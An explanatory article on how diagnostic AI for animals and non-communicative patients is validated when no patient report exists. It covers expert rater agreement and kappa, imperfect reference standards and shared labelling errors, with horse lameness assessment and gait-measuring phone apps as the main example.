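# Validating diagnostic AI when the patient cannot report symptoms

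## How a diagnosis is checked when the patient cannot speak

Diagnostic AI is software that judges a patient's condition from a recording, such as a photograph, an X-ray or a trace of brain activity. Developers test it by comparing its judgement in each case with an answer they already have. For pain, that answer normally comes from patients saying how much something hurts. Horses, newborns, people with advanced dementia and brain-injured patients who do not respond cannot do this, so developers of diagnostic tools for them need another source for the answer.

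A horse with its ears back and its nostrils tight may be in pain, but it may also be tired or wary of the person holding the camera. A vet can score its face on the Horse Grimace Scale, which, according to *How facial expressions reveal acute pain in domestic animals*, gives 0 to 2 points to each of six features, such as the ears, eyes and chewing muscles, for a maximum of 12. Software can produce the same kind of score from a photograph. If its developers say it is 90% accurate, they might mean that it matched vets' ratings of the same photographs nine times in ten, that it could tell horses after surgery from horses before it, or that it picked out the horses that improved on a painkiller. None of these is the same as being right about pain nine times in ten. If one horse in ten is in pain, even a program that always returns "no pain" is 90% accurate, although it detects no cases.

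### The state, its sign and the label

In a dataset of horse photographs, "pain" can refer to a state, a sign or a label. The state is what the horse feels. The sign is anything a camera, electrode or observer can detect, such as flattened ears or a limp. The label is the word or number someone enters next to the recording. The model is trained on signs and labels, without access to the state. The same problem arises with seizures and awareness, though it is less severe for seizures because a seizure is an electrical event in the brain that electrodes can record. No existing instrument measures what a horse feels or whether a silent patient is conscious.

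A patient can look in pain for another reason, or be in pain without showing it. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) reproduces photographs of horses with tetanus, one with its jaw muscles locked and one with the third eyelid pushed out over the eye. Both faces somewhat resemble that of a horse in pain, but the main cause is the disease's effect on nerves and muscles. A horse with tetanus may also be in pain, but its face alone cannot confirm this. Horses are prey animals and may suppress obvious signs of pain, so a calm face is weak evidence of comfort.

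The label adds another chance of error, because the person recording it can misread the sign. A proxy label stands in for a state nobody can observe. A tool's reference standard is the label or test against which developers score it, whether or not that standard is fully correct. Many papers still call the reference standard "ground truth". *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) notes that CLAIM, a reporting guideline for AI in medical imaging, dropped that phrase in 2024 because a label may be uncertain.

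Sinmez and colleagues call the main risk "circular validation". People define a category, choose examples of it, label them and train a model to reproduce the labels. Someone then presents the model's output as independent confirmation that the category was sound.

### Five sources of labels

The simplest check is an expert's rating. It works on any recording, including old ones, and draws on the expert's knowledge of the species. But experts can agree closely and still be wrong. Häger, Biernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Sheep Grimace Scale as an indicator of post-operative distress and pain*, filmed sheep before and after surgeons cut and plated a shin bone. Six scorers, who did not know which pictures came from before the operation, rated the faces. Their scores had an intraclass correlation (an agreement measure for numerical scores, with 1 as perfect) of 0.92. Yet when the choice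 was simply "pain" or "no pain", the judgements were right for only 68.2% of 66 pictures, half taken before surgery and half after. Most of the errors were false alarms, as the counts work out to 27 of the 33 pictures from after surgery judged correctly but only 18 of the 33 from before. The study also counted every picture taken after surgery as "pain", although the sheep were on painkillers and may have been fairly comfortable in some of them.

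An instrument's reading doesn't depend on who takes it or what they expect, but it may track something other than the patient's state. Häger and colleagues also measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the sheep's saliva. It returned to its starting level within a week of the operation, yet every sheep still limped on day 17. Neither measurement establishes whether the sheep were still suffering by then. Weight loss can also indicate suffering in a laboratory animal, but Mason (2026), in *Assessing laboratory animal welfare*, points out that fluid in the abdomen can hide the loss, and that an acutely ill animal may be dying before it has lost much weight.

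Experimenters can also produce the condition on purpose. *Going Deeper than Tracking* (Broomé, Feighelstein and colleagues, 2022), a survey of twenty works on recognising pain and emotion in animal images, describes two methods for horses, a blood-pressure cuff around a foreleg and chilli extract on the skin. Both cause moderate, reversible pain under ethical regulation, and both come from research on human volunteers, who could report what they felt. The advantage of inducing pain is that the experimenter knows when the stimulus began without having to judge it from the horse's face. But how much it hurts that particular horse is still a guess. The procedure may also frighten the animal, and Broomé and colleagues warn that a stressed horse without pain can look somewhat like a horse in acute pain. About half the works in the survey based their labels on how the animal behaved, and the rest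 on what had happened to it.

Response to treatment can be strong evidence because the treatment acts on the pain or anxiety itself. If a horse's ears come forward an hour after a painkiller, that links ear position to pain in a way that studying photographs cannot. Mason gives the example of rodents in a raised, cross-shaped maze, which tend to stay in the two arms that have walls. Anti-anxiety drugs reduce the time they spend there, which supports reading the behaviour as anxiety. As Mason notes, this assumes that the drug changes feelings in the way researchers think it does. A sedative may relax a horse's face whether or not the horse was in pain, and a painkiller that fails may be the wrong one.

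Finally, a diagnosis can be checked against what later happens to the patient, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the original recording. In the sheep study, a few animals had faces that looked worse than their clinical scores suggested, and post-mortem examination later found failed implants in them, which supports the facial assessments. However, a later outcome may reflect something other than the condition being diagnosed. Alkhattab and Bokhary, who reviewed AI for finding infections at the roots of teeth, describe two studies that labelled X-rays by how treatment had turned out three and nine years later. Such labels test whether a model can predict the result of treatment, not whether it can find the infection in the X-ray.

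Mason proposes collecting several kinds of evidence that rest on different assumptions, since a sign that passes tests with unrelated weaknesses is harder to explain away. Mason does not expect even careful work to solve the underlying problem completely, because experience is private.

### Agreement between raters

When labels come from experts, researchers usually report how well the experts agreed, and the usual measure is kappa. Two vets watch the same 100 horses trot, and each calls every horse lame or sound. They agree on 70. Part of that is worth little, because two people handing out verdicts at random would also agree quite often. Kappa takes the chance part out:

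$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each vet kept their own totals of "lame" and "sound" verdicts but assigned them at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement. Cohen's kappa is for two raters and Fleiss' kappa is for more.

Suppose two vets examine the same 100 horses for lameness. Both call 40 lame and both call 30 sound, so they agree on 70. The first vet alone calls another 15 lame, and the second vet alone calls a different 15 lame, so each calls 55 horses lame and 45 sound. By chance they would agree on "lame" for 0.55 × 0.55 of the horses and on "sound" for 0.45 × 0.45, which adds up to 0.505. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is (0.70 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505), or 0.39.

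The same two vets might then examine 100 horses at a yard where lameness is rare. They agree that 5 are lame and 65 are sound. They again disagree on the other 30, with each vet calling 15 lame that the other calls sound.

| | Both say lame | Both say sound | Disagree | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many lame horses | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70% | 50.5% | 0.39 |
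| Few lame horses | 5 | 65 | 30 | 70% | 68% | 0.06 |

The raw agreement is the same, but in the second yard most of it would be expected by chance. Each vet there calls 80 horses in 100 sound, so two vets giving verdicts at random at that rate would be expected to agree on 68. The rarity of the condition causes the drop. The drop also appears among the horses that at least one vet called lame, where the vets agree on 40 of 70 in the first yard and 5 of 35 in the second.

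Statisticians know this as the kappa paradox, and *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes a case where agreement is high and kappa is below zero. Some regard the paradox as a defect and prefer a coefficient called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, AC1 stayed close to the raw agreement where kappa dropped sharply. For the two yards above, AC1 rises from 0.41 to 0.56 while kappa falls. That seems to make AC1 a worse choice if the lame horses are the ones that matter. But kappa's critics are right that a kappa from a referral clinic is not comparable with one from a yard full of healthy horses, and that a low kappa does not prove the raters were careless. The full table of counts is more informative than either coefficient.

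Disagreement among experts also limits the standard to which a model can be held. One response is an expert equivalence test, which checks whether an AI differs from human experts no more than they differ from one another.

### Scoring a model against an imperfect reference

Overall accuracy does not show which kinds of mistakes a tool makes, so medical papers report two figures: sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test catches, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Calculating either figure requires knowing which patients have the condition.

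Errors in the reference standard can make a perfect model look inaccurate. For example, if 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and the reference has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it will label 240 patients as ill (160 correctly and 80 wrongly) and 760 as healthy (720 correctly and 40 wrongly). A model that flags exactly the 200 ill patients will flag only 160 of the 240 labelled ill, an apparent sensitivity of 66.7%, and clear 720 of the 760 labelled healthy, an apparent specificity of 94.7%.

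A model that simply copies the reference, errors included, scores 100% on both counts. It is instructive to add one more model, exactly as accurate as the copy but with errors that have nothing to do with the reference's:

| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 94.7% |
| Copies the reference | 80% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
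| Same accuracy, unrelated errors | 80% | 90% | 56.7% | 86.3% |

The lower two models are equally good for patients, but their apparent sensitivities differ by more than 40 points. The copy also scores higher than the perfect model. The simulations in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* show the same pattern. Estimates of the differences in sensitivity and specificity between two tests were badly wrong only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not.

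Label errors are also more misleading when the disease is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect model and scored it against imperfect labels of the kind a language model might extract from radiology reports. With 10% of patients ill, and labels that caught every case but had 90% specificity, the perfect model appeared to be about 53% sensitive. In 1,000 patients, those labels would mark 190 as ill, but only 100 of them would be real cases, and the model would flag only those 100.

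If the accuracy of the reference is known, a formula can undo some of the damage. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested several and favoured this one, from Staquet and colleagues:

$$\text{corrected sensitivity}=\frac{g\,Sp_R-b}{e-N(1-Sp_R)}$$

$N$ is the number of patients, $g$ the number the model flags, $b$ the number of flagged patients who are negative on the reference, $e$ the number of all patients who are positive on the reference, and $Sp_R$ the reference's specificity. For the perfect model above, the formula gives (200 × 0.9 − 40) / (240 − 100), which is the correct 100%. For a real cell test for precancerous changes in people with HIV, the correction raised the estimated sensitivity from 0.65 to 0.89.

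For the model that copies the reference, however, the formula gives 216 / 140, a sensitivity of 154%. The formula assumes that the model and the reference err independently, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that it fails when they do not. A sensitivity above 100% is obviously wrong, but a model that shares only some of the reference's errors can produce a wrong figure that looks reasonable. The formula also requires the reference's accuracy, which nobody knows for pain in horses. One way to avoid needing it is to use latent class models, which estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests at once without treating any of them as the truth.

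### Random noise and shared error

The size of a reference standard's error rate matters less than whether the errors are independent. Random label noise consists of mistakes that different raters make independently, so combining more raters' labels reduces it. If five vets are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 94% of the time.

A shared error is a mistake that most raters make on the same cases. Adding similar raters does not remove it and only makes the wrong answer look more secure. Hammarberg, Egenvall and colleagues (2015), in *Rater agreement of visual lameness assessment in horses during lungeing*, showed 86 vets videos of trotting horses, a few of which the researchers had made temporarily lame by putting pressure on the sole of one hoof. In two of the videos the lame leg was the left hind, but about two-thirds of the vets chose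 the left front.

A model can make the same errors as human readers, either because it learned them from its training labels or because it sees the same image. Of the 44 dental AI studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary examined, 34 scored the model against a human reading of the same image it had received, or did not make clear what they had used. In jaws from human cadavers, a single digital X-ray revealed only 27% of the infections that tissue examination confirmed, so a reader and a model can agree that a diseased tooth is healthy. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate that a model with a reported sensitivity of 90% against such readings would catch about 26% of the disease if it behaved just as its labels do. This figure is hypothetical, since a real model might detect disease that the readers overlook. They also found one commercial product family with a sensitivity of 92.3% against readers of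 the same images and 47.9% against specialists reading separate three-dimensional scans. The two evaluations also differed in patients and design, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the reference standard.

When a model and the labels used for scoring share errors, people who use the model can also appear more accurate than they are. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from a deliberately mediocre AI. The AI had been trained on labels from a public image collection. Scored against labels from that same collection, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it. A new panel of one radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images, found arthritis in five that the collection listed as healthy, and judged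 23 too uncertain to call. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. Under the old labels, students had been marked correct if they followed the AI in missing a diseased knee listed as healthy, and wrong if they spotted the disease. These results are only suggestive, because the study was small, discarding 23 images makes any effect harder to detect, and the panel's own agreement was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18 on the full grading scale.

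A cruder version of the problem occurs when the model's output goes directly into the reference. A 2025 commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, a study of commercial software for dog and cat X-rays, criticized the study for defining the right answer as the majority opinion of the radiologists and the software together. Keeping the software out of the vote fixes that, but it does not help with infections that never showed up on the X-ray. For those cases, Alkhattab and Bokhary argue that the label has to come from information the model did not have. Three-dimensional scans are one possible source for teeth, although in the same cadaver jaws they too missed about one infection in ten.

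## Horse lameness judged by eye: how often vets agree and when the majority is wrong

Lameness is an uneven gait, usually caused by pain in a leg. To find the leg, a vet watches the horse trot in a straight line and often on the lunge, in a circle at the end of a long rein. The vet's judgment determines which leg to examine further, and it can also become a training label. In *Discrimination of the Lame Limb in Horses Using a Machine Learning Method*, Poizat, Gérard and colleagues (2025) trained a program to identify the lame leg from movement measurements. One of five specialist vets watched each of the 287 horses trot and labelled it as sound or as lame in a particular leg, and a program trained on such labels also learns the vets' mistakes.

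### What a vet sees at the trot

At the trot, a horse with a sore front leg keeps its head higher while that leg carries weight and drops it further when the other front leg lands, so the head nods. With a sore hind leg, the pelvis sinks less while that leg is on the ground. Vets therefore watch the head for front-leg lameness and the pelvis for hind-leg lameness. The pelvis is harder to judge because it moves less. Starke and May (2021), in *Robustness of five different visual assessment methods*, point out that vets have no clear guidelines for judging it and use several methods.

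A sore hind leg can also make the head nod. If the left hind leg hurts, the horse lowers its head to shift weight forwards as that leg and the right front land together. The head is then low while the right front is on the ground and high while the left front is, just as it would be if the left front were sore.

Rhodin, Persson-Sjodin and colleagues (2018), in *Vertical movement symmetry of the withers in horses*, measured this misleading head nod in ten sound horses, which they made temporarily lame by tightening bolts against the sole of one hoof. Six of the ten showed the nod whichever hind leg was sore. In 8 of the 21 hind-leg trials that produced a nod, the head moved more unevenly than the pelvis. The movement of the withers, the ridge between the shoulder blades, helped show whether the sore leg was in front or behind. When a front leg was sore, the head and withers both pointed to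 that leg, but when a hind leg was sore, they pointed to opposite front legs. This is little help to someone judging by eye, because the withers move only slightly and the horse's head or hindquarters hide them from anyone in front or behind.

Vets then grade what they see, but they use different scales. Macaire, Hanne-Poujade and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetry Thresholds Reflecting the Visual Assessment of Forelimb Lameness on Circles*, describe the British scale as running from 0 for a sound horse to 10 for one that will not put weight on the leg. The American Association of Equine Practitioners (AAEP) uses 0 to 5. According to *The Clinical Pharmacology and Therapeutic Evaluation of Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a horse that is consistently lame at the trot but not obviously lame at the walk gets a 3 on the AAEP scale, however severe the lameness is. The German clinic studied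 by Hardeman, Egenvall and colleagues (2022), in *Visual lameness assessment in comparison to quantitative gait analysis data in horses*, uses an adapted version on which slight lameness at the trot alone is a 1 and moderate lameness a 2. If a dataset pooled grades from clinics with different scales, some of the disagreements in it would come from the scales rather than the horses.

### How often vets agree

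Keegan, Dent and colleagues (2010), in *Repeatability of subjective evaluation of lameness in horses*, had two to five clinicians examine each of 131 horses in person. The clinicians had nearly 19 years of experience on average. After watching a horse trot in a straight line, they agreed on whether a given leg was lame 76.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. Their agreement depended heavily on how lame the horse was:

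| What the clinicians had to decide | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Is this leg lame? (average grade above 1.5) | 93.1% | 0.86 |
| Is this leg lame? (average grade 1.5 or below) | 61.9% | 0.23 |
| Is the horse lame, and which leg is worst? (after a full examination) | 51.6% | 0.37 |

Some of the difference between the top two rows comes from how the researchers divided the cases. If one of three clinicians calls a leg sound (grade 0), the other two grades must total more than 4.5 for the average to exceed 1.5, so disputed legs tend to end up in the lower group. Still, vets would hardly need software to find the obvious cases, and their labels are least dependable for the mild ones.

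Keegan and colleagues had a few experienced clinicians assess each horse, whereas Hammarberg and colleagues showed every horse to a large, mixed group of vets. They filmed 23 riding horses on the lunge and put 60 clips of 20 seconds each, including ten repeats, into an online survey. For each clip, vets chose which leg they would examine first or said that the horse needed no further investigation. Of the 194 vets who started the survey, 94 finished. The researchers excluded eight whose answers contradicted each other, leaving 86, half of whom worked only with horses and had more than five years of orthopaedic experience. They also dropped three clips that too many vets found inadequate.

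Fleiss' kappa was 0.31 overall, 0.38 among the experienced vets and 0.25 among the less experienced vets. The majority answers of the two groups differed in 9 of the 57 remaining clips, so a developer who recruited only one group would have got different labels for about one clip in six depending on which group they chose.

Hammarberg and colleagues also reported agreement separately for front-leg lameness, hind-leg lameness and soundness. They sorted the clips by what most vets had chosen because nobody knew the correct answer for most of the horses.

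| Most common answer | Clips | Average share of vets choosing it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| A front leg | 22 | 69% | 0.33 |
| A hind leg | 10 | 47% | 0.11 |
| Sound | 15 | 57% | 0.08 |

The kappa of 0.08 for sound horses understates how well the vets agreed, because of the kappa paradox. The most common answer for all 15 clips in this group was "sound", and even if nine in ten vets had given that answer for each clip, kappa would have been about zero. The front-leg and hind-leg groups each include both left and right legs, so their kappas are easier to compare, and they suggest that lameness is much harder to judge in hind legs. The vote shares also suggest this, since on average fewer than half the vets chose the most common answer when it was a hind leg.

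The vets were not very consistent with themselves either. On the ten repeated clips the median intra-rater kappa was 0.57, and for the least consistent tenth of vets it was 0.21 or lower. Some of the disagreement between vets must therefore be random label noise, which a larger panel would reduce.

But not all of the error is random. Starke and Oosterlinck (2019), in *Reliability of equine visual lameness classification as a function of expertise*, showed computer-animated horses to people attending a veterinary seminar. The researchers had programmed the movement, so they knew the right answer. Viewers looking for front-leg lameness correctly judged 72% of the sound horses to be sound, but those looking for hind-leg lameness did so for only 28%, which means they often saw lameness that was not there. Years of experience made no significant difference, and confident viewers did no better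 than hesitant ones. Hammarberg's experienced vets agreed with each other more, but they may have learned to look at the same things without becoming more accurate.

Raters also tend to find something wrong when they judge horses' backs. Spoormakers, Graat and colleagues (2021), in *Rater agreement for assessment of equine back mobility at walk and trot*, asked 70 vets, physiotherapists and students to rate how freely 12 horses moved their backs. All 12 had passed a clinical examination as sound, yet 72% of the scores indicated reduced movement, and about a third were low enough to call for further examination or treatment. The raters agreed very poorly on individual horses (intraclass correlations below 0.2), but their average score was below normal for every aspect of movement. Averaging all 70 opinions would therefore consistently rate healthy horses as having stiff backs. There is no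 accepted standard for normal back movement, so the raters could be right, but that seems unlikely.

### Eight clips in which the lame leg was known

Eight of Hammarberg's clips showed two horses that researchers had deliberately made lame, one leg at a time. The vets' judgments of these clips can therefore be checked for accuracy as well as agreement.

| Leg made lame | Horse and direction of circle | Vets choosing that leg | Most common answer |
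|---|---|---|---|
| Left front | Horse 1, left | 75.3% | Left front |
| Left front | Horse 1, right | 87.7% | Left front |
| Right front | Horse 2, right | 72.0% | Right front |
| Left hind | Horse 1, right | 22.4% | Left front (65.9%) |
| Left hind | Horse 1, left | 22.7% | Left front (68.0%) |
| Left hind | Horse 2, left | 41.9% | Tie with left front (41.9%) |
| Right hind | Horse 1, right | 40.5% | Right hind |
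| Right hind | Horse 1, left | 68.7% | Right hind |

The most common answer was right for all three front-leg clips. Of the five hind-leg clips, it was right in two, wrong in two and tied in one. On average, 78% of vets found the lame front leg and 39% found the lame hind leg, according to the paper's table (its text gives 74% and 37%). When the left hind was lame, the most common wrong answer was always the left front, as the misleading head nod would predict. Almost no one called these horses sound, so the vets usually detected a problem even when they chose the wrong leg.

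A larger panel would be more likely to choose the wrong leg. If 65.9% of vets wrongly choose the left front, a random panel of three has a 73% chance of a majority for that leg, and a panel of eleven has an 87% chance. With all 86 vets, the wrong label is practically certain.

Suppose a developer trains a model on the vets' most common answer for each horse. A horse whose head and pelvis both move unevenly on the left is labelled "left front", and the model learns that this combination means a sore front leg. If it has learned the vets' mistake, it would match their labels on all seven clips without a tied vote and appear 100% accurate, despite identifying the lame leg in only five. A model that identifies the lame leg every time would match only five of the labels and appear 71% accurate. Training on the full spread of votes would preserve the minority who chose the left hind, but the left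 front would still be the most likely answer.

The film may well contain enough information to get these cases right. Rhodin and colleagues found that the movement of the withers distinguishes the two kinds of nod, and a model trained on horses whose lame leg was known could learn to use it. Training on the majority vote would not reward this, because when the head and withers indicate different legs, the label would often match the head.

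Eight clips of two horses are too few to estimate an error rate. The two clips that the majority got outright wrong involved the same leg of the same horse, filmed in two directions, so they are closer to one observation than two. All the clips show horses on the lunge, where even a sound horse moves unevenly, especially in the inner hind leg. Pressure on the sole may not change a horse's movement in the same way as, say, a diseased joint.

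Vets can agree much more often under other conditions. Valle, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of video angle on detection of induced front limb lameness*, made six horses lame in a front leg and showed films of them to three specialists. When the horse trotted straight towards the camera, all three always agreed on whether it was lame. When it trotted away and then back, they all agreed in only half the cases. The study did not include hind legs. The misleading nod also occurs off the lunge, and Rhodin and colleagues recorded it in horses trotting straight ahead on a treadmill. They think that vets may blame the wrong leg fairly often in practice, but nobody has measured how often.

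### What the clips leave out

Clinicians reasonably reply that no vet diagnoses a horse from a 20-second film. Vets also ask about the horse's history, feel its legs, bend its joints, and take X-rays or scans. van Weeren, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *What is lameness and what (or who) is the gold standard*, summarise a letter in which three clinicians, Bathe, Judy and Dyson, made a similar argument against relying on gait-measuring equipment. They accepted that the equipment detects movement better than the eye, but held that only an experienced clinician can put together everything else that matters. Valle and colleagues, who favour video for some purposes, also say it should not replace a live examination, where the vet can touch the horse, listen to its footfalls and vary its speed.

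In Keegan's study, vets did not agree more after a full examination than after watching the horse trot in a straight line, which suggests the extra information did not help a great deal. They agreed on whether a leg was lame 76.6% of the time after the straight-line trot and 72.9% after the full examination, with kappa almost unchanged at 0.44 and 0.45. According to Hammarberg and colleagues, the full examination could include lungeing and tests in which the vet flexes a joint before the horse trots off. The result is weak evidence about X-rays or scans, which might still settle many of the disputes.

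Film does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement when Hardeman and colleagues compared live and filmed assessments. Four vets at the German clinic, each with at least eight years of orthopaedic experience, examined 23 cases during their normal work. At least three months later, all four watched films of the same horses. The median kappa for which leg was lame was 0.64 between live and film verdicts, and 0.58 between vets who had all watched the film. It was 0.53 between vets' film verdicts and their own earlier live ones, though each vet had only five to seven horses to compare.

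Agreement between the vets was well above the 0.31 that Hammarberg and colleagues found, but the task was easier. The four vets were colleagues, the horses trotted in a straight line, and everyone knew that a colleague had already found each horse lame in exactly one leg. Even so, in 11 of the 23 cases at least one vet watching the film chose a different leg from the vet who had examined the horse. The vets agreed less on how lame the horses were, with median kappas between 0.25 and 0.38.

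### Nerve blocks and expectation

A vet's strongest evidence during the examination is often diagnostic anaesthesia, also called a nerve block. The vet numbs part of the leg and watches the horse trot again. If the lameness disappears, the pain was probably in the numbed part. Like other responses to treatment, this should provide better labels than watching alone. However, the vet usually judges the result by eye, knowing where the injection went and hoping that it worked.

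Arkell, Archer and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias affecting the interpretation of the results*, tested whether knowing that a horse has had a nerve block affects how observers grade it. Eighteen observers (four orthopaedic experts, four non-experts and ten final-year students) graded eight horses from 0 to 10, sometimes knowing about the block and sometimes not. Knowing increased the average difference in grade by 0.4. This is a small effect, less than the 0.6 by which an observer's own grades typically differed when they saw the same horse twice. But that inconsistency goes in both directions and tends to average out over many horses, whereas a bias towards seeing the expected change does not.

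A small bias matters most when the lameness is mild. Hardeman and colleagues, whose 23 cases included 48 nerve blocks, counted a block as positive if the horse improved by half a grade on the clinic's 0-to-5 scale, but they noticed that the vets had trouble scoring a change that small. After a block, one grade also corresponded to a different amount of measured unevenness, which might mean that the vets' expectations affected their scores. But the change went in opposite directions for front and hind legs, and the vets always saw the films from before the block first, so the study can't show what caused it.

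A vet's expectations can also reinforce an earlier mistake. A vet who mistakes a compensating head nod for a sign of soreness in the left front leg may numb that leg. If the horse then moves slightly better because it has warmed up, the vet may conclude that the block worked and diagnose the wrong leg. The Horse's *Mistakes in Interpreting Diagnostic Analgesia* reports a conference talk in which Schramme listed 16 reasons why vets misread blocks, including warming up, examining the wrong leg and bias towards the expected result. These mistakes can harm the horse, since the sore leg goes untreated and an injection into a joint carries a small risk of infection.

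A diagnostic block is also not an independent check on a gait-measuring system if the vet judging the block has seen the system's readings. Pfau, Bolt and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this problem in *Linear Discriminant Analysis for Investigating Differences in Upper Body Movement Symmetry*. Their data came from two hospitals where clinicians could see the measurements while deciding whether a block had worked.

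To get better labels, a developer could film each horse before and after the nerve block and show the clips in random order to vets who didn't know the order or which leg had been numbed. If the left hind leg was sore but the injection had gone into the left front, those vets would have no particular reason to see an improvement.

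## Gait sensors and phone apps: does measured asymmetry mean pain?

Vets disagree about lameness partly because the movements they look for are small and quick. Sensors and phone apps can measure those movements to within a few millimetres and calculate movement asymmetry, the left-right difference in how far a horse's head or pelvis rises and falls at the trot. A developer could use that measurement as a label instead of a vet's opinion. There is good evidence that the devices measure movement accurately, but much less that uneven movement means the horse is in pain.

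### From a trotting horse to a number

A trotting horse's head and pelvis each sink and rise twice per stride, once for each diagonal pair of legs. A plot of either one's height over time has two valleys and two peaks per stride. In a perfectly even horse, the valleys are equally deep and the peaks equally high. A horse with a sore front leg nods its head, which makes one valley in the head's plot shallower than the other.

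Sensors and phones obtain this wave in different ways. The Lameness Locator, made by the American company Equinosis, has one accelerometer on top of the horse's head, another on its pelvis, and a gyroscope above the right front hoof to mark the strides. Its software integrates acceleration once to get speed and again to get height. Sleip, a Swedish phone app, needs only video. Neural networks find the pixel positions of the head, pelvis and hooves in each frame. The software uses the hoof positions to separate the strides, and filters out movement that is too slow or too fast to belong to the trot.

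After that the arithmetic is much the same. If a stride has valleys at heights $v_1$ and $v_2$ and peaks at $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

$$\text{MinDiff}=v_2-v_1,\qquad \text{MaxDiff}=p_1-p_2$$

Suppose a horse's head drops to 37 mm below its average height in one half of the stride and 25 mm below it in the other, with peaks 35 mm and 33 mm above. The difference between the low points (MinDiff) is 12 mm, and the difference between the peaks (MaxDiff) is 2 mm. MinDiff mostly reflects how much weight the horse puts on each leg, and MaxDiff how hard it pushes off. The software averages each difference over all the strides in a run, and the sign shows which side is affected. Because some horses' heads move up and down more than others', Sleip also divides each difference by the full range of the movement, here 72 mm, which gives a MinDiff of 0.17.

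Users of the Equinosis system usually call a horse asymmetric if either head measurement exceeds 6 mm or either pelvis measurement exceeds 3 mm. *Effect of meloxicam treatment on movement asymmetry in riding horses in training* (Persson-Sjodin, Hernlund and colleagues, 2019) notes that the manufacturer recommends using these thresholds alongside a full lameness examination, and that they are close to the published margin of error for repeated measurements. If a horse exceeds a threshold, a second run will therefore probably show asymmetry too, but that alone doesn't mean the threshold separates horses in pain from those without it.

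Horses near the threshold can also cross it from one measurement to the next. In the horses that Persson-Sjodin and colleagues followed, asymmetry on hard ground typically changed by 3.7 mm at the head and 1.4 mm at the pelvis between measurements, and in some horses it changed far more.

### How closely phones match motion-capture cameras

*Is Markerless More or Less?* (Lawin, Byström and colleagues, 2023) tested Sleip on 25 horses at a Swedish animal hospital. A phone on a tripod filmed each horse while 13 fixed cameras tracked reflective markers on its head and pelvis. Under good conditions, such camera systems locate a marker to within a millimetre. Two horses had too few usable strides, which left 23.

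Averaged over a run, the phone and camera measurements differed by 2.2 mm for both the head and the pelvis. The largest differences were 8.7 mm and 6.5 mm, in two horses with very uneven gaits, and neither changed which leg looked affected. Measurements of single strides were much less reliable. For the head, the two systems could differ by about 20 mm in either direction on the same stride, so the app depends on averaging over many strides.

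An error of 2.2 mm is small beside a 6 mm threshold for the head but not beside a 3 mm threshold for the pelvis. Lawin and colleagues published the averages for every horse, and applying the 3 mm threshold to the pelvis figures gives different phone and camera results for 3 of the 23 horses. Judged against the cameras, the phone would have missed two horses with uneven pelvic movement and flagged one whose pelvic movement was even. This is only a rough guide because the threshold was designed for a different system. All 23 horses were above the head or pelvis threshold on both systems, so the study had no even horses on which to test for false alarms.

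RealHorse, a rival app, works with a handheld phone. Key, Kirkegaard and colleagues compared it with motion-capture cameras in 59 horses trotting in a straight line and 24 on a circle (*Validation of a handheld smartphone markerless gait-analysis tool*, 2026).

| Average error over a run | Straight line | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 1.4 mm | 2.8 mm |
| Withers | 1.4 mm | 1.8 mm |
| Croup (top of the hindquarters) | 1.1 mm | 3.3 mm |

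The errors on a straight line are smaller than Sleip's, although the two studies used different horses and tracked slightly different points. On a circle, the error at the croup is larger than the usual pelvis threshold.

Five of the Sleip study's nine authors worked for Sleip, and three of the RealHorse study's five authors worked for RealHorse's maker. This is a reason to want independent tests, but it would be more worrying if the authors had judged the horses by eye instead of taking reference measurements from a separate instrument. In both studies, the phone's error is smaller than the natural variation in how a horse moves. Lawin and colleagues cite earlier work in which repeated measurements of the same horses over about a month varied by 18 mm at the head and 6 mm at the pelvis. The phones therefore measure movement well enough to be useful for a horse trotting in a straight line.

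### Uneven horses that their owners think are sound

A team at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU) measured 222 riding horses in training whose owners considered them free from lameness and had noticed no problems with their performance. According to the team's paper, *Head and pelvic movement asymmetries in riding horses in training*, 72.5% exceeded the asymmetry thresholds when trotting in a straight line.

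Horses at the top of their sport move no more symmetrically. Zetterberg, Persson-Sjodin and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of movement asymmetries in high-performing riding horses*, measured 123 horses that competed at a high level in showjumping, dressage or eventing. On hard ground, 69% were asymmetric, and 37% had at least one measurement more than double the threshold. Vets measure asymmetries of this size in lame horses. Results also varied with the surface, as 26 of the 103 horses measured on both hard and soft ground were asymmetric on only one of them.

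If training and injuries cause the unevenness, very young horses should have little of it. Zetterberg, Leclercq and colleagues (*Prevalence of vertical movement asymmetries at trot*, 2023) tested this in 54 foals aged 4 to 13 weeks, most of them running loose beside their mothers. By the same thresholds, 19 of 23 Standardbreds (a breed used for trotting races) and 14 of 31 Swedish Warmbloods counted as asymmetric.

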